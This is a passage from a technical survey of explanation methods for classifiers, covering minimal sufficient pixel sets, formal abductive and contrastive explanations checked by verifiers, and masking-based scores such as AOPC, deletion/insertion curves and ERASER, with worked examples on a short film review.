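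More optimisation did not improve this result. On one of the models, SEAMS scored 79.6% with 50 steps, which took five seconds per image, and 73.1% with 500 steps, which took 49 seconds. The researchers attribute the drop to longer runs producing sparser masks, which rank fewer pixels and so do worse when the test keeps a fixed 10%. They also acknowledge that a SEAMS region is sufficient only together with the filler, which still contains traces of the original photograph.

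The regions differ greatly between classifiers. Trędowicz and colleagues compared masks for the same images from a vision transformer and from ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Among masks that preserved the class probability, those from repeated runs on one network had a correlation of about 0.84, compared with 0.27 for those from different networks. The masks did about equally well in masking tests, so the networks seem to depend on different parts of the same photograph.

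### Delta debugging inside the network

In DD-CAM, Khadka and colleagues use delta debugging, Zeller and Hildebrandt's procedure for shrinking files that crash a program, to find the internal units that a classifier needs for its decision. The procedure splits the current set of units into groups and masks each group in turn. If the predicted class stays the same, it discards that group and repeats the process with the remaining units. If masking any of the groups changes the class, it splits the set into smaller groups.

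The paper illustrates this with eight units, of which the decision needs only units 2 and 4:

| Units left | Groups masked in turn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} | class survives without the second group, so discard it |
| 1 to 4 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | class changes both times, so split further |
| 1 to 4 | {1} | class survives, so discard 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | {2, 3}, {4} | class changes both times, so split further |
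| 2, 3, 4 | {2}, {3} | class survives without 3, so discard it |
| 2, 4 | {2}, {4} | class changes both times, so stop |

The search ends with {2, 4} after 11 tests. It saves more tests when there are many units and few are needed, because a single test can discard half the units. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of units. The tests in the last row also prove that the set is 1-minimal, since the search stops only when masking any one of the remaining units alone changes the class.

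For networks that add up the contributions of their feature maps, Khadka and colleagues use a shortcut that tests each unit once, and they state that the guarantee still holds. But the guarantee can fail when a unit counts against the predicted class. Suppose the network predicts the class as long as the total is above 0, the bias is −1.5, and units A, B and C contribute +1, −3 and +4. The total is 0.5. Masking A lowers it to −0.5, so the search keeps A. Masking B raises it to 3.5, so the search removes B. The search then keeps C, because A alone gives −0.5. The result is {A, C}, but C alone gives 2.5, so a second pass would remove A.

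DD-CAM makes a heat map by weighting each unit in the final set by how much the class score falls without it, adding up the weighted units and enlarging the result to the size of the image. The guarantee covers the units, not the pixels in the heat map. Each feature map spans the whole image, so a set of feature maps doesn't identify a region until the method turns it into a heat map. Keeping only the highlighted pixels is a different test, and the classifier may then predict a different class.

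Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven other class activation mapping methods, which build heat maps out of a model's internal units, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight models. They sorted the models into three groups and scored the methods on six measures in each group. DD-CAM came first in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Some of the wins were very narrow, such as 0.3120 against 0.3113, and the 15 wins are not independent because one of the six measures is an average of three others. DD-CAM took one and a half to two seconds per image, while the gradient-based methods mostly took a few hundredths of a second.

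They also compared the heat maps with boxes that radiologists had drawn on 1,000 chest X-rays. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.263 for DD-CAM, 0.181 for the best competing method and 0.060 for Grad-CAM, the best-known method in the family. But only about 31% of the area that DD-CAM highlighted lay inside the radiologists' boxes, and agreement with radiologists measures the heat maps' plausibility rather than their faithfulness to the classifier.

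### Ranking pixels by responsibility

Hana Chockler and colleagues start from a formal theory of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which Halpern and Chockler adapted to image classifiers. They define an explanation as a set of pixels that is sufficient for the class when a fixed filler covers all the others, provided that no smaller subset of them is. A pixel's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation does. If two pixels are sufficient together but not alone, each has a responsibility of 1/2.

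Computing responsibility exactly is intractable, so their tool, ReX, estimates it:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles, and run the classifier on every combination of them with the others masked.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility based on the smallest combination that contains it and keeps the class. If the left half of the image is needed, its two rectangles get 1/2 each.
3. Cut the responsible rectangles into four again and repeat. When two rectangles are needed together, leave one intact while cutting the other.
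4. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
5. Do all this from 20 random starting cuts, and average the results into a ranking of the pixels.
6. Starting from a fully masked image, restore pixels in order of rank until the original class returns.

If the important part lies in the middle of the image, a single cut may leave all four rectangles necessary, so the cut doesn't help narrow the search. ReX therefore averages over many random cuts and, unlike LIME, doesn't depend on a fixed segmentation. It needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients or internal values.

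The final set of pixels is sufficient, because step 6 tests it. It may not be minimal, though Chockler and colleagues describe it as very close to minimal. The procedure shows only that the last pixel was needed, since the class had not returned before that pixel was added. An earlier pixel may have become unnecessary as later ones were added, and ReX doesn't check for this.

Chockler and colleagues also applied step 6 to the rankings of other methods, so the sizes are comparable. The table gives the average share of the image that each method needed on ImageNet photographs. RISE ranks pixels by averaging the classifier's scores over thousands of random maskings.

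| Method | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |

ReX needed the fewest pixels on all three networks, but the number of pixels often depended more on the network than on the method. The paper gives 3% to 5% as the typical size of an explanation, which is right for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt but far too low for the vision transformer. ReX took about six seconds per image, including step 6.

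A set's size is a reasonable measure of how many unnecessary pixels it contains, but a very small sufficient set can be meaningless to a person. In a second, more direct test, Chockler and colleagues pasted black blocks into photographs in places where the blocks didn't change the predicted class. There is little reason for an explanation to include such a block. On ResNet50, 97% of the area of ReX's explanations lay outside the block, compared with 85% to 92% for the other methods.

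### Swapping in parts of another image

Removing parts of an image, like deleting words, can't add the features needed for another class. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) adds them by copying parts from a second photograph. The method starts with a query image of one class, such as a crested auklet, and a "distractor" image that the network assigns to another, such as a red-faced cormorant. It then looks for the fewest parts of the auklet image to replace with parts of the cormorant image so that the network classifies the result as a cormorant.

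The parts are cells in the network's last convolutional layer. Write f(I) for the grid of cells for the query I, and f(I′) for the grid for the distractor I′. The edited grid is

(1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′),

where a has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, P rearranges the distractor's cells so that any of them can go anywhere, and ∘ applies a's entries cell by cell. The aim is to change the class with as few 1s in a as possible. Some limit of this kind is essential, because replacing every cell would turn the auklet into the cormorant and explain nothing.

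Finding the smallest set of swaps that changes the decision takes too long, so Goyal and colleagues make one swap at a time. At each step they try every cell of the distractor in every position of the query and keep the swap that most raises the probability of the distractor's class. They stop when that class becomes more probable than the original. A 16 by 16 grid has 65,536 possible swaps per step, though each test runs only the part of the network after the grid. A faster version uses gradient descent to choose the swap. On bird photographs, it found the same solution as trying every swap at each step in 80% of cases.

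In the auklet example, the swap replaces the beak. An ordinary heat map might also highlight the crown and neck, but these look similar in both species, so they don't explain why the network chose one over the other. Goyal and colleagues used such pairs of highlighted regions to teach people to tell bird species apart, and the learners did better than those who saw only example photographs.

Greedy swapping doesn't guarantee the smallest edit, and the result depends on the distractor. For example, a cormorant photographed from behind has no beak to copy. The search may also swap unrelated parts, such as a wing for a patch of sky, if that helps to change the class. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) addresses the last two problems by using several distractors and requiring the swapped regions to show matching parts. Vermeire and Martens point out that the person explaining the decision may have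 no images of the other class. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) observes that when such images are available, swapping suits classes that differ only in small details.

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) uses swaps to explain mistakes. The method takes a misclassified image and 20 correctly classified ones. It dims the area around each cell of the misclassified image in turn to measure how much that cell contributes to the wrong answer. It then replaces the cell that contributes most with one from the other images that the network represents similarly and that raises the probability of the correct class. It repeats the measurement and replacement until the answer is correct or it has made 100 swaps.

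In one example, the network had labelled a cactus wren a roadrunner. The method traced the error to the bird's head and found that the area around the feet mattered most for the correct label. Because the method chooses the cell first, it doesn't have to try every possible swap. It took 5.2 seconds per image, compared with 6.7 for the method of Goyal and colleagues. The similarity requirement keeps the edits plausible, but fewer swaps might also correct the label.

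### One image, several sufficient regions

Most of these methods return one region per image, but Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, looked for several. Their search divides the image into 16 superpixels, removes the one that changes the class score least, divides what is left into 16 again, and continues until any further removal would change the class. This leaves a small sufficient region, which they call a minimal sufficient view. The search then masks that region in the original image and, if the class does not change, looks for another view in the remainder.

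In a photograph that ResNet-101 labels "Egyptian cat", the search found six views with no pixels in common. One shows the right eye and the stripes on the face, another the left ear, and another the stripes on the body. Any one of the six is enough for ResNet-101 to give the same label when the rest of the image is greyed out. The search continues only while the label stays the same, so masking the first five views together did not change it. Masking the sixth as well changed the label to a kind of butterfly.

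Like the cat photograph, other images can contain more than one sufficient region. Chockler and colleagues extracted four separate explanations from a photograph of a starfish. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle, they found one sufficient region around the rear tyre and another made up mostly of the front tyre.

Kawano and colleagues also counted the views for all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. ResNet-101 correctly classified 53.8% of the images with one view, 80.8% of those with two and 93.7% of those with ten or more. Part of the reason may be that clear, typical photographs have more views and are easier to classify. Among the photographs that the network labelled "pizza", those with more than five views showed typical pizzas with tomato sauce and toppings, while those with one view showed plainer pizzas or no pizza. But the pattern also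 held across a range of ImageNet classifiers, whose average number of views had a rank correlation of 0.93 with their accuracy.

The exact number of views matters less than the pattern, because dividing the image more finely at each step produces more and smaller views. The views are also not unique, since a different first view can leave different pixels for the rest. Because the search masks each view before looking for the next, it can't find two sufficient regions that overlap.

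The phrase "the critical region" is therefore misleading for many photographs. The cat's left ear is sufficient for the decision, but masking it doesn't change the decision. As in the film review, a flip set usually has to include part of every sufficient set, so it can be large and scattered. Vermeire and Martens found that slow searches and long explanations typically came from images with plenty of evidence for the predicted class spread across them.

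Attribution methods may also disagree because an image can have several regions that are each sufficient for the classification. Kawano and colleagues applied five attribution methods to the cat photograph. Some highlighted the eyes, some the nose and some the ears. At least for the eyes and the ears, the network could have given the same answer from the highlighted part alone.

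## Can a critical set be proved minimal?

Delta debugging guarantees a 1-minimal result, but only for the one value it puts in place of a masked unit. With a different value, the same set might no longer preserve the class. Formal explanation methods avoid this dependence by considering every value the other features could take. They can prove that a set is sufficient and minimal, though so far only for fairly small models.

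### Every value instead of one

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define two kinds of explanation. Let v be an input and c its class. A set S of features is sufficient if

C(x) = c for every x that agrees with v on S.

A subset-minimal set of this kind is an abductive explanation. A set E can flip the class if

C(x) ≠ c for at least one x that agrees with v everywhere outside E.

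A subset-minimal flip set of this kind is a contrastive explanation. The search for it may try different replacement values, whereas SEDC and similar methods fix them in advance.

Few sets of pixels can guarantee a decision when all the other pixels may take any value. Methods for neural networks therefore often consider only inputs within a small distance ε of the original, a region called a ball. For example, each pixel outside the set might become at most 5% brighter or darker. In text, *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) applies bounded changes to word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words.

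Sufficiency in this strict sense is monotone, meaning that fixing more features never undoes it. A 1-minimal set is therefore also subset-minimal, and one test per feature in the set is enough to prove that it is minimal. But each test must cover every allowed input.

### Each kind determines the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that the abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

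A set S of features is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. If S shared no feature with some contrastive explanation E, then changing E could flip the class while S stayed fixed, so S would not be sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some change outside S flips the class. The changed features must include a contrastive explanation, and S shares no feature with it.

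The film review "dull plot but superb gripping acting" shows the duality and how much the results depend on which changes are allowed. The table uses the weights from the first section.

| What can happen to a free word | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| deletion | {superb, gripping} | {superb}, {gripping} |
| replacement by any word in the review | {superb}, {gripping}, {acting, plot, but} | {superb, gripping, acting}, {superb, gripping, plot}, {superb, gripping, but} |

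With deletion, the only contrastive explanation is "superb" and "gripping" together, so the smallest sufficient sets are "superb" alone and "gripping" alone. With replacement, changing either word to a second "dull" flips the verdict, so every sufficient set must contain both. Changing all three of "acting", "plot" and "but" to "dull" also flips it, with a score of −0.8, so a sufficient set must also contain at least one of those three words. The word "plot" has a weight of zero, but keeping it prevents another "dull" from taking its place.

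In both rows, the original "dull" appears in no abductive or contrastive explanation. In general, a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, according to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022).

### Testing one feature at a time

The standard search for an abductive explanation starts with every feature fixed:

1. Pick a feature that the search has not tried yet, and free it along with all the features freed so far.
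2. Ask a verifier whether any allowed values of the free features can change the class.
3. If they can't, leave the feature free. If they can, fix it again and keep it in the explanation.
4. Repeat until the search has tried every feature.

Suppose the search goes through the review from left to right, and free words can only be deleted. It frees "dull", "plot" and "but", and then "superb", because "gripping" still guarantees the verdict. It has to keep "gripping" but can free "acting", so the result is {gripping}. If "gripping" had come before "superb", the result would have been {superb}. The order can affect the size of the explanation as well as its content, so implementations usually start with the features that influence the output least.

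The search makes one query per feature, or 784 for a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of images with 28 by 28 pixels. For each query, a verifier looks for a proof. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, show how it can find one in a toy network with the input (0, 1, 1). They fix the last two features and let the first take any value from 0 to 1. A neuron that computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ then has a value between 3 and 5. Passing such ranges through the network gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2, so the network chooses class 2 for every value of the first feature in that range.

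Overlapping ranges don't prove that the class can change, because the calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. In many networks each neuron is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the verifier can consider these two cases separately. Each additional neuron can double the number of cases. The general problem is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

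Verifiers therefore often run out of time before deciding whether a feature can be removed. The safe response is to keep the feature, as Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) do in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. The final set is still provably sufficient, but it is not provably minimal, because it may contain features that a longer run would have removed.

### How hard it is to find the smallest set

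The difficulty of finding a minimum-size set depends on the type of model, as shown in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) and, for neural networks, in earlier work cited in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan and colleagues). In the table, "fast" means the time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and "hard" means no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

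| Model | Checking that a set is sufficient | Smallest contrastive set | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | fast | fast | fast |
| Decision tree | fast | fast | hard |
| Ensemble of trees or linear models | hard | hard | harder still |
| Neural network | hard | hard | harder still |

For a decision tree, each leaf with a different class from the input's determines which features would have to change for the input to reach it. Going through these leaves therefore gives all the contrastive explanations, and *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that this takes polynomial time. A sufficient set must include at least one of the features that would have to change for each leaf. The smallest such set is a minimum-size hitting set, and finding one is NP-hard.

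"Harder still" refers to a class of problems called Σ₂ᴾ. A single altered input with a different class proves that a small contrastive set for a neural network works, but no single example can prove that a small sufficient set does, and checking one is already a hard problem. For ensembles, two linear models voting are enough to make explanations hard to compute, while ensembles of a few decision trees remain tractable.

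One response is to require only that the guarantee hold with a probability of, say, 95%. This allows smaller sets, but the guarantee is no longer monotonic, because fixing another feature can lower the probability that the class stays the same. *Unifying Formal Explanations* notes that finding even a subset-minimal set for a decision tree then becomes NP-hard.

The duality gives a practical way to find a minimum-size sufficient set. Every sufficient set must hit (share an element with) every contrastive explanation, so the smallest set that hits those found so far can't be larger than the smallest sufficient set. If a verifier confirms that this set is sufficient, it must be minimum-size. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that computing contrastive examples and their hitting sets is often more efficient than searching directly for a minimum-size explanation,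 even though finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard.

### Speeding up the proofs

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation each query needs by shrinking the network. It merges neurons that behave similarly and tracks the error this introduces, so the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output. A set that is sufficient for the small network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the set isn't sufficient for the small network, the method looks for an input that changes the small network's class and tries it on the original. If the original's class changes too, the feature being tested must stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

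The table compares this with the standard search on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The last two rows give the average number of features in the explanation with search time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per image, standard | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Average time per image, with merging | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
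| Size at the time limit, standard | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Size at the time limit, with merging | 204 | 308 | 231 |

Both searches reach the same explanation if they have enough time, so the smaller sizes only reflect faster progress. Even with merging, explaining a traffic sign took almost three hours. The networks were also small by current standards. The one for traffic signs had two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

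Bassan and colleagues also used the verifier to check two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, which look for sufficient sets by sampling. Only 25% of Anchors' sets for MNIST and 3% for CIFAR-10 were provably sufficient. For SIS, the figures were 22% and 0%. A set that passes many random tests may therefore still not be provably sufficient. The sets may still have done what they were designed to do, since Anchors aims to preserve the class with high probability, and a single exception is enough to fail the verifier's test.

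Other work makes fewer queries or reuses earlier ones. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) tries to free several features with one query and, if that fails, tries them one at a time. *FAME* (2026) accepts explanations that may be too large, but measures how far they are from a minimal one in the worst case.

Elsaleh and colleagues have the verifier store combinations of "on" and "off" neurons that it has already ruled out. This made two other verification tasks 1.35 and 1.92 times as fast, but barely improved explanations. Of 1,000 traffic-sign images, only 70 produced combinations that later queries could reuse. For those 70, the average explanation shrank from 849 to 844 features within the time allowed.

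### Models that are easier to explain

Another option is to choose a model whose structure makes proofs easier. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

For a positive decision, a verifier can compute how far each fᵢ could fall if its feature were free. The search frees the features with the smallest possible falls first and stops just before the combined falls could make the score negative. The features still fixed form the smallest sufficient set, by the same reasoning as SEDC's guarantee for linear classifiers. Binary search over the ordered features finds the stopping point, so the number of queries to the whole model grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

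Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, compared this method with the standard search, which freed the least sensitive features first. On a breast cancer data set, the new method's average explanation had 4.0 features instead of 16.3 and took 36 seconds instead of 637. On credit data, however, both methods needed about 3.8 features. On home-loan applications, the new method gave smaller explanations but took longer, 318 seconds instead of 250.

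They also replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced test values. This took five to seven seconds and gave smaller sets, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on the loan data. Testing many values of one feature can still miss a narrow dip in its curve.

Additive models can't represent features that matter only in combination. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that allowing even small groups of features to interact makes the smallest sufficient set as hard to find as in a general neural network. The difficulty arises when a feature belongs to several groups, because its value may lower one group's score while raising another's.

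If the overlapping groups can be merged into small separate ones, the method for additive models works again, with each merged group treated as a single feature. This gave smaller explanations than the standard search on all nine data sets and was faster on seven. For the loan data, the average explanation contained 21% of the features instead of 55%, and took 12 minutes instead of 50.

For models with too much overlap, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter definition of sufficiency, under which a shared feature can take a different value in each group. Suppose one group contributes −2 when a free feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and another contributes 3 and −2 respectively. The total is 1 either way, so the decision stays positive. Under the stricter definition, both groups can contribute −2 at once, for a total of −4, so the feature has to be fixed. These sets are always sufficient, but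 may be larger than necessary. They were the smallest on only four of the nine data sets.

### Small flips, large guarantees

Ignatiev and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on 21 data sets with 7 to 60 features each, and explained 3,755 predictions. The median contrastive explanation had one feature, while the median abductive explanation had 15. The duality helps explain this difference, because any feature that can flip the class when changed on its own must be in every sufficient set. If many features can each flip the class, a large set is needed to guarantee the decision.

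A contrastive explanation doesn't specify what values the features should change to, or whether the decision would stay flipped if other features changed too. Ignatiev and colleagues add both. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), it outputs 0, and {x₂} is a contrastive explanation. In the fuller version, changing x₂ to 1 while keeping x₁ at 1 makes the output 1, regardless of x₃.

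To compute it, the method first finds a contrastive explanation and an altered input that flips the class, then an abductive explanation of the altered input's new class. This took an average of 0.3 seconds per prediction, but the networks had at most 1,121 parameters, while image classifiers have millions. To guarantee the new class, the median explanation listed 17 features to keep besides the one to change.

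### What the guarantee covers

A proof that a set is minimal holds only for the changes it allows, so when those changes are limited to a ball around the input, the result depends on the radius. *VeriX* (2022) notes that the abductive explanation is the empty set if no change within the ball can flip the class, and the whole input if changing any single feature can flip it. A larger ball adds inputs on which a sufficient set must keep the class unchanged, so the smallest such set can grow but not shrink.

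If the ball lets each pixel become only slightly brighter or darker, a proof shows that holding certain pixels fixed protects the decision against slight changes to the rest, including the carefully chosen changes that fool classifiers. A ball this small doesn't contain the image with the other pixels removed, so the proof, unlike a masking test, doesn't show that the classifier could do without them.

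Allowing every possible value covers removal, but it also covers images of random noise and reviews such as "dull dull dull superb gripping dull". *Unifying Formal Explanations* reports that critics find such guarantees too rigid because they can lead to very large or uninformative explanations. The traffic-sign explanations of Elsaleh and colleagues, which allowed every value, are an example. If each pixel of a 32 by 32 image counts as one feature, 844 features are more than four-fifths of the image. But these were the harder images, and the time limit probably left some unnecessary pixels in the explanations.

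Explanations that use concepts instead of pixels are shorter and can be computed for larger networks. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) locate concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" in a classifier's internal representation of an image and erase them in different combinations. For some images of ships, keeping "harbour" was enough to preserve the decision. They applied the method to ResNet18 and VGG19, which are far larger than the networks in the other experiments.

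To make this computationally feasible, they assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the original decision into a different one. Erasing all the free concepts at once is then the worst case, which they can check with a single run of the network's final part. They support the assumption with experiments but don't prove it, and erasing one concept can alter others in practice. The explanations are also relative to one way of erasing concepts, so they still depend on a replacement operator.

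Another approach is to keep the proofs but exclude impossible inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues cite work that adds domain constraints, such as a rule that a patient can't be both eight years old and retired. Excluding inputs never makes the smallest sufficient set larger. Such rules are easy to write for patient records, but no comparable list describes what makes a photograph realistic.

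## How does masking turn an explanation into a score?

Proofs are still out of reach for most large classifiers, and explanations of those classifiers usually take the form of attributions. Nearly every masking test of an attribution follows the same four steps:

1. Sort the parts of the input by their attribution.
2. Mask them in that order, one at a time or in groups.
3. Run the classifier on each masked copy, and record the probability of the original class or whether the class has changed.
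4. Reduce these records to one number, and average it over many inputs.

The explanation scores differ mostly in the last step. The film review "dull plot but superb gripping acting" is short enough that we can compute them by hand. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the classifier's score s into a probability, so the full review's score of 3.0 becomes a 95.3% probability of "positive". The classifier's decision changes when this probability falls below 50%.

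Suppose two attribution methods rank the six words differently:

- Ranking A: superb, gripping, acting, plot, but, dull
- Ranking B: superb, acting, gripping, plot, but, dull

Ranking A follows the classifier's weights exactly. Ranking B puts "acting", with a weight of 0.2, ahead of "gripping", with a weight of 2.0, so a good scoring method should give A the better score. The table shows the probability of "positive" as the words disappear in each order.

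| Words removed | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.574 |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 4 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 5 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 6 | 0.378 | 0.378 |

The columns differ only in the row for two deletions, so if a score based on these deletions differs between the two rankings, the difference comes from that row. The probability rises at the end because the last word deleted, "dull", counted against the verdict.

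### Scores from the whole curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed the first widely used score of this kind for photographs. They generalised an earlier test, often called pixel flipping, that inverted black-and-white pixels one by one. (The "flip" in that name is the pixel's, not the decision's.) Their version masks small squares, starting with the most relevant, an order known as MoRF (most relevant first). Write f(x) for the class score of the original image and f(xₖ) for the score after k maskings. The area over the perturbation curve is

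AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(xₖ)], summed from k = 0 to L,

where L is the total number of maskings. It is the average drop in the score, so a higher AOPC is better. A ranking that puts the important parts first makes the score drop early, and every later step then adds a large drop to the average.

The same procedure can run in reverse, with the least relevant parts first (LeRF). If the ranking is good, the class score should barely move until the end. Samek and colleagues combined the two curves into the area between perturbation curves:

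ABPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(xₖ, LeRF) − f(xₖ, MoRF)].

A higher ABPC is also better. ABPC is lower when a ranking places some important parts at the top but others at the bottom. AOPC can fail to reflect this error if the test stops after a small part of the image.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the deletion and insertion curves in *RISE*, along with their attribution method. For deletion, they set the top-ranked pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, and measure the area under the class probability curve. A small area is good because it means the probability fell quickly. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels in order of rank, so a large area is good. A later section explains why they chose different fillers for the two curves.

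For the review, insertion starts from an empty text. The table shows all four scores, with the areas calculated under straight lines joining the points. The last column shows the number of classifier runs, excluding the one on the full review.

| Score | Better | Ranking A | Ranking B | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | higher | 0.58 | 0.53 | 6 |
| ABPC | higher | 0.51 | 0.44 | 11 |
| Deletion area | lower | 0.32 | 0.39 | 6 |
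| Insertion area | higher | 0.91 | 0.90 | 6 |

A scores better on all four measures, though only slightly on insertion. Restoring "superb" alone brings the probability to 0.88, so it matters little whether "gripping" or "acting" is restored next. Deletion separates the rankings more clearly because the classifier's decision stays positive until both strong words are removed.

The four scores largely overlap. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that MoRF and LeRF scores can be converted into deletion and insertion scores. If the filler is the same and the masking continues to the end, the MoRF curve is the deletion curve, and the LeRF curve read from right to left is the insertion curve. When two rankings of the same input are compared this way, the one with the higher AOPC also has the smaller deletion area, so it is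 better by both scores.

Studies often differ in how much of the image they mask. Samek and colleagues masked about a sixth of each image, while Petsiuk and colleagues masked all of it. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists studies that stopped at 3.6%, 30% and 50% of the pixels. Two published deletion scores may therefore not be comparable even if they have the same name.

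### What the first curves showed

Samek and colleagues compared three ways of making heat maps. Sensitivity maps show the size of the gradient at each pixel, deconvolution runs the network's layers backwards from the output to the image, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the pixels. For each image, they replaced 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, covering 15.7% of the area, and repeated this ten times to average out the randomness. With 5,040 images per data set, each kind of heat map required about five million runs of the network. Two such configurations took roughly 36 hours on a workstation.

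LRP had the highest AOPC on all three data sets, and deconvolution came second. On SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, the sensitivity maps did worse than a random order. The researchers suggest that this is because the network had learned from a different collection, so its gradients were unreliable on these photographs. They also point out that a gradient shows which small changes would alter the score, not which parts of the image produced it.

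All five researchers had also helped develop LRP. They argue that the test doesn't favour LRP, because the masking doesn't use LRP's rule for dividing up the score.

The heat maps outscored the random order by much more on ImageNet photographs than on the two collections of scenes. Samek and colleagues attribute this to clutter, since a crowded scene contains evidence for its class almost everywhere and even random masking soon destroys some of it. AOPC also rose as a small network became more accurate during training. An AOPC value therefore means little on its own, and comparisons make sense only between explanations of the same network on the same images.

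Petsiuk and colleagues proposed their scores as an alternative to checking whether a heat map's peak falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. If a network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, an accurate heat map will highlight the road, which counts against it in the box test but improves its deletion score.

On ImageNet photographs and ResNet50, their own method did best on both scores:

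| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE may have had an advantage here because it rates pixels by the class probability of partly masked images, which is close to what the insertion curve measures.

Masking more pixels at each step reduces the number of classifier runs needed to compute a curve. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, masking 224 pixels at a time takes 224 runs, and masking one at a time takes 50,176.

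Researchers have since adapted the curves to models that don't choose a single class. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) replaces the class probability with the similarity between the detector's output on the masked image and the original detection. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) still uses AOPC and ABPC on three-dimensional medical scans. It masks the scans the same way to compute the attributions and to test them, so its scores apply only to that way of masking.

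### Scores for highlighted words

A highlighter that returns a set of words without ranking them has no curve, but it can still get a score. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text data sets in which people had marked the passages that supported the right answer, and proposed two scores for a model's own highlights. Write p(·) for the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x, and r for the highlighted words. Then

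comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r).

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the highlighted words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted words remain, and lower is better. The name "sufficiency" is misleading, since a high score means that the words were *not* sufficient.

To use these scores on a ranking, one must choose how many of the top words to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues use the average length of the human highlights in the data set. Alternatively, they average the scores over five cut-offs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and call the result AOPC as well. The table gives both versions for the review, with two words as the fixed cut-off. Rounded up to whole words, the five cut-offs are one, one, one, two and three words.

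| Score | Better | Ranking A | Ranking B | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top two words | higher | 0.77 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness, five cut-offs | higher | 0.51 | 0.43 | up to 5 |
| Sufficiency, top two words | lower | −0.03 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Sufficiency, five cut-offs | lower | 0.03 | 0.05 | up to 5 |

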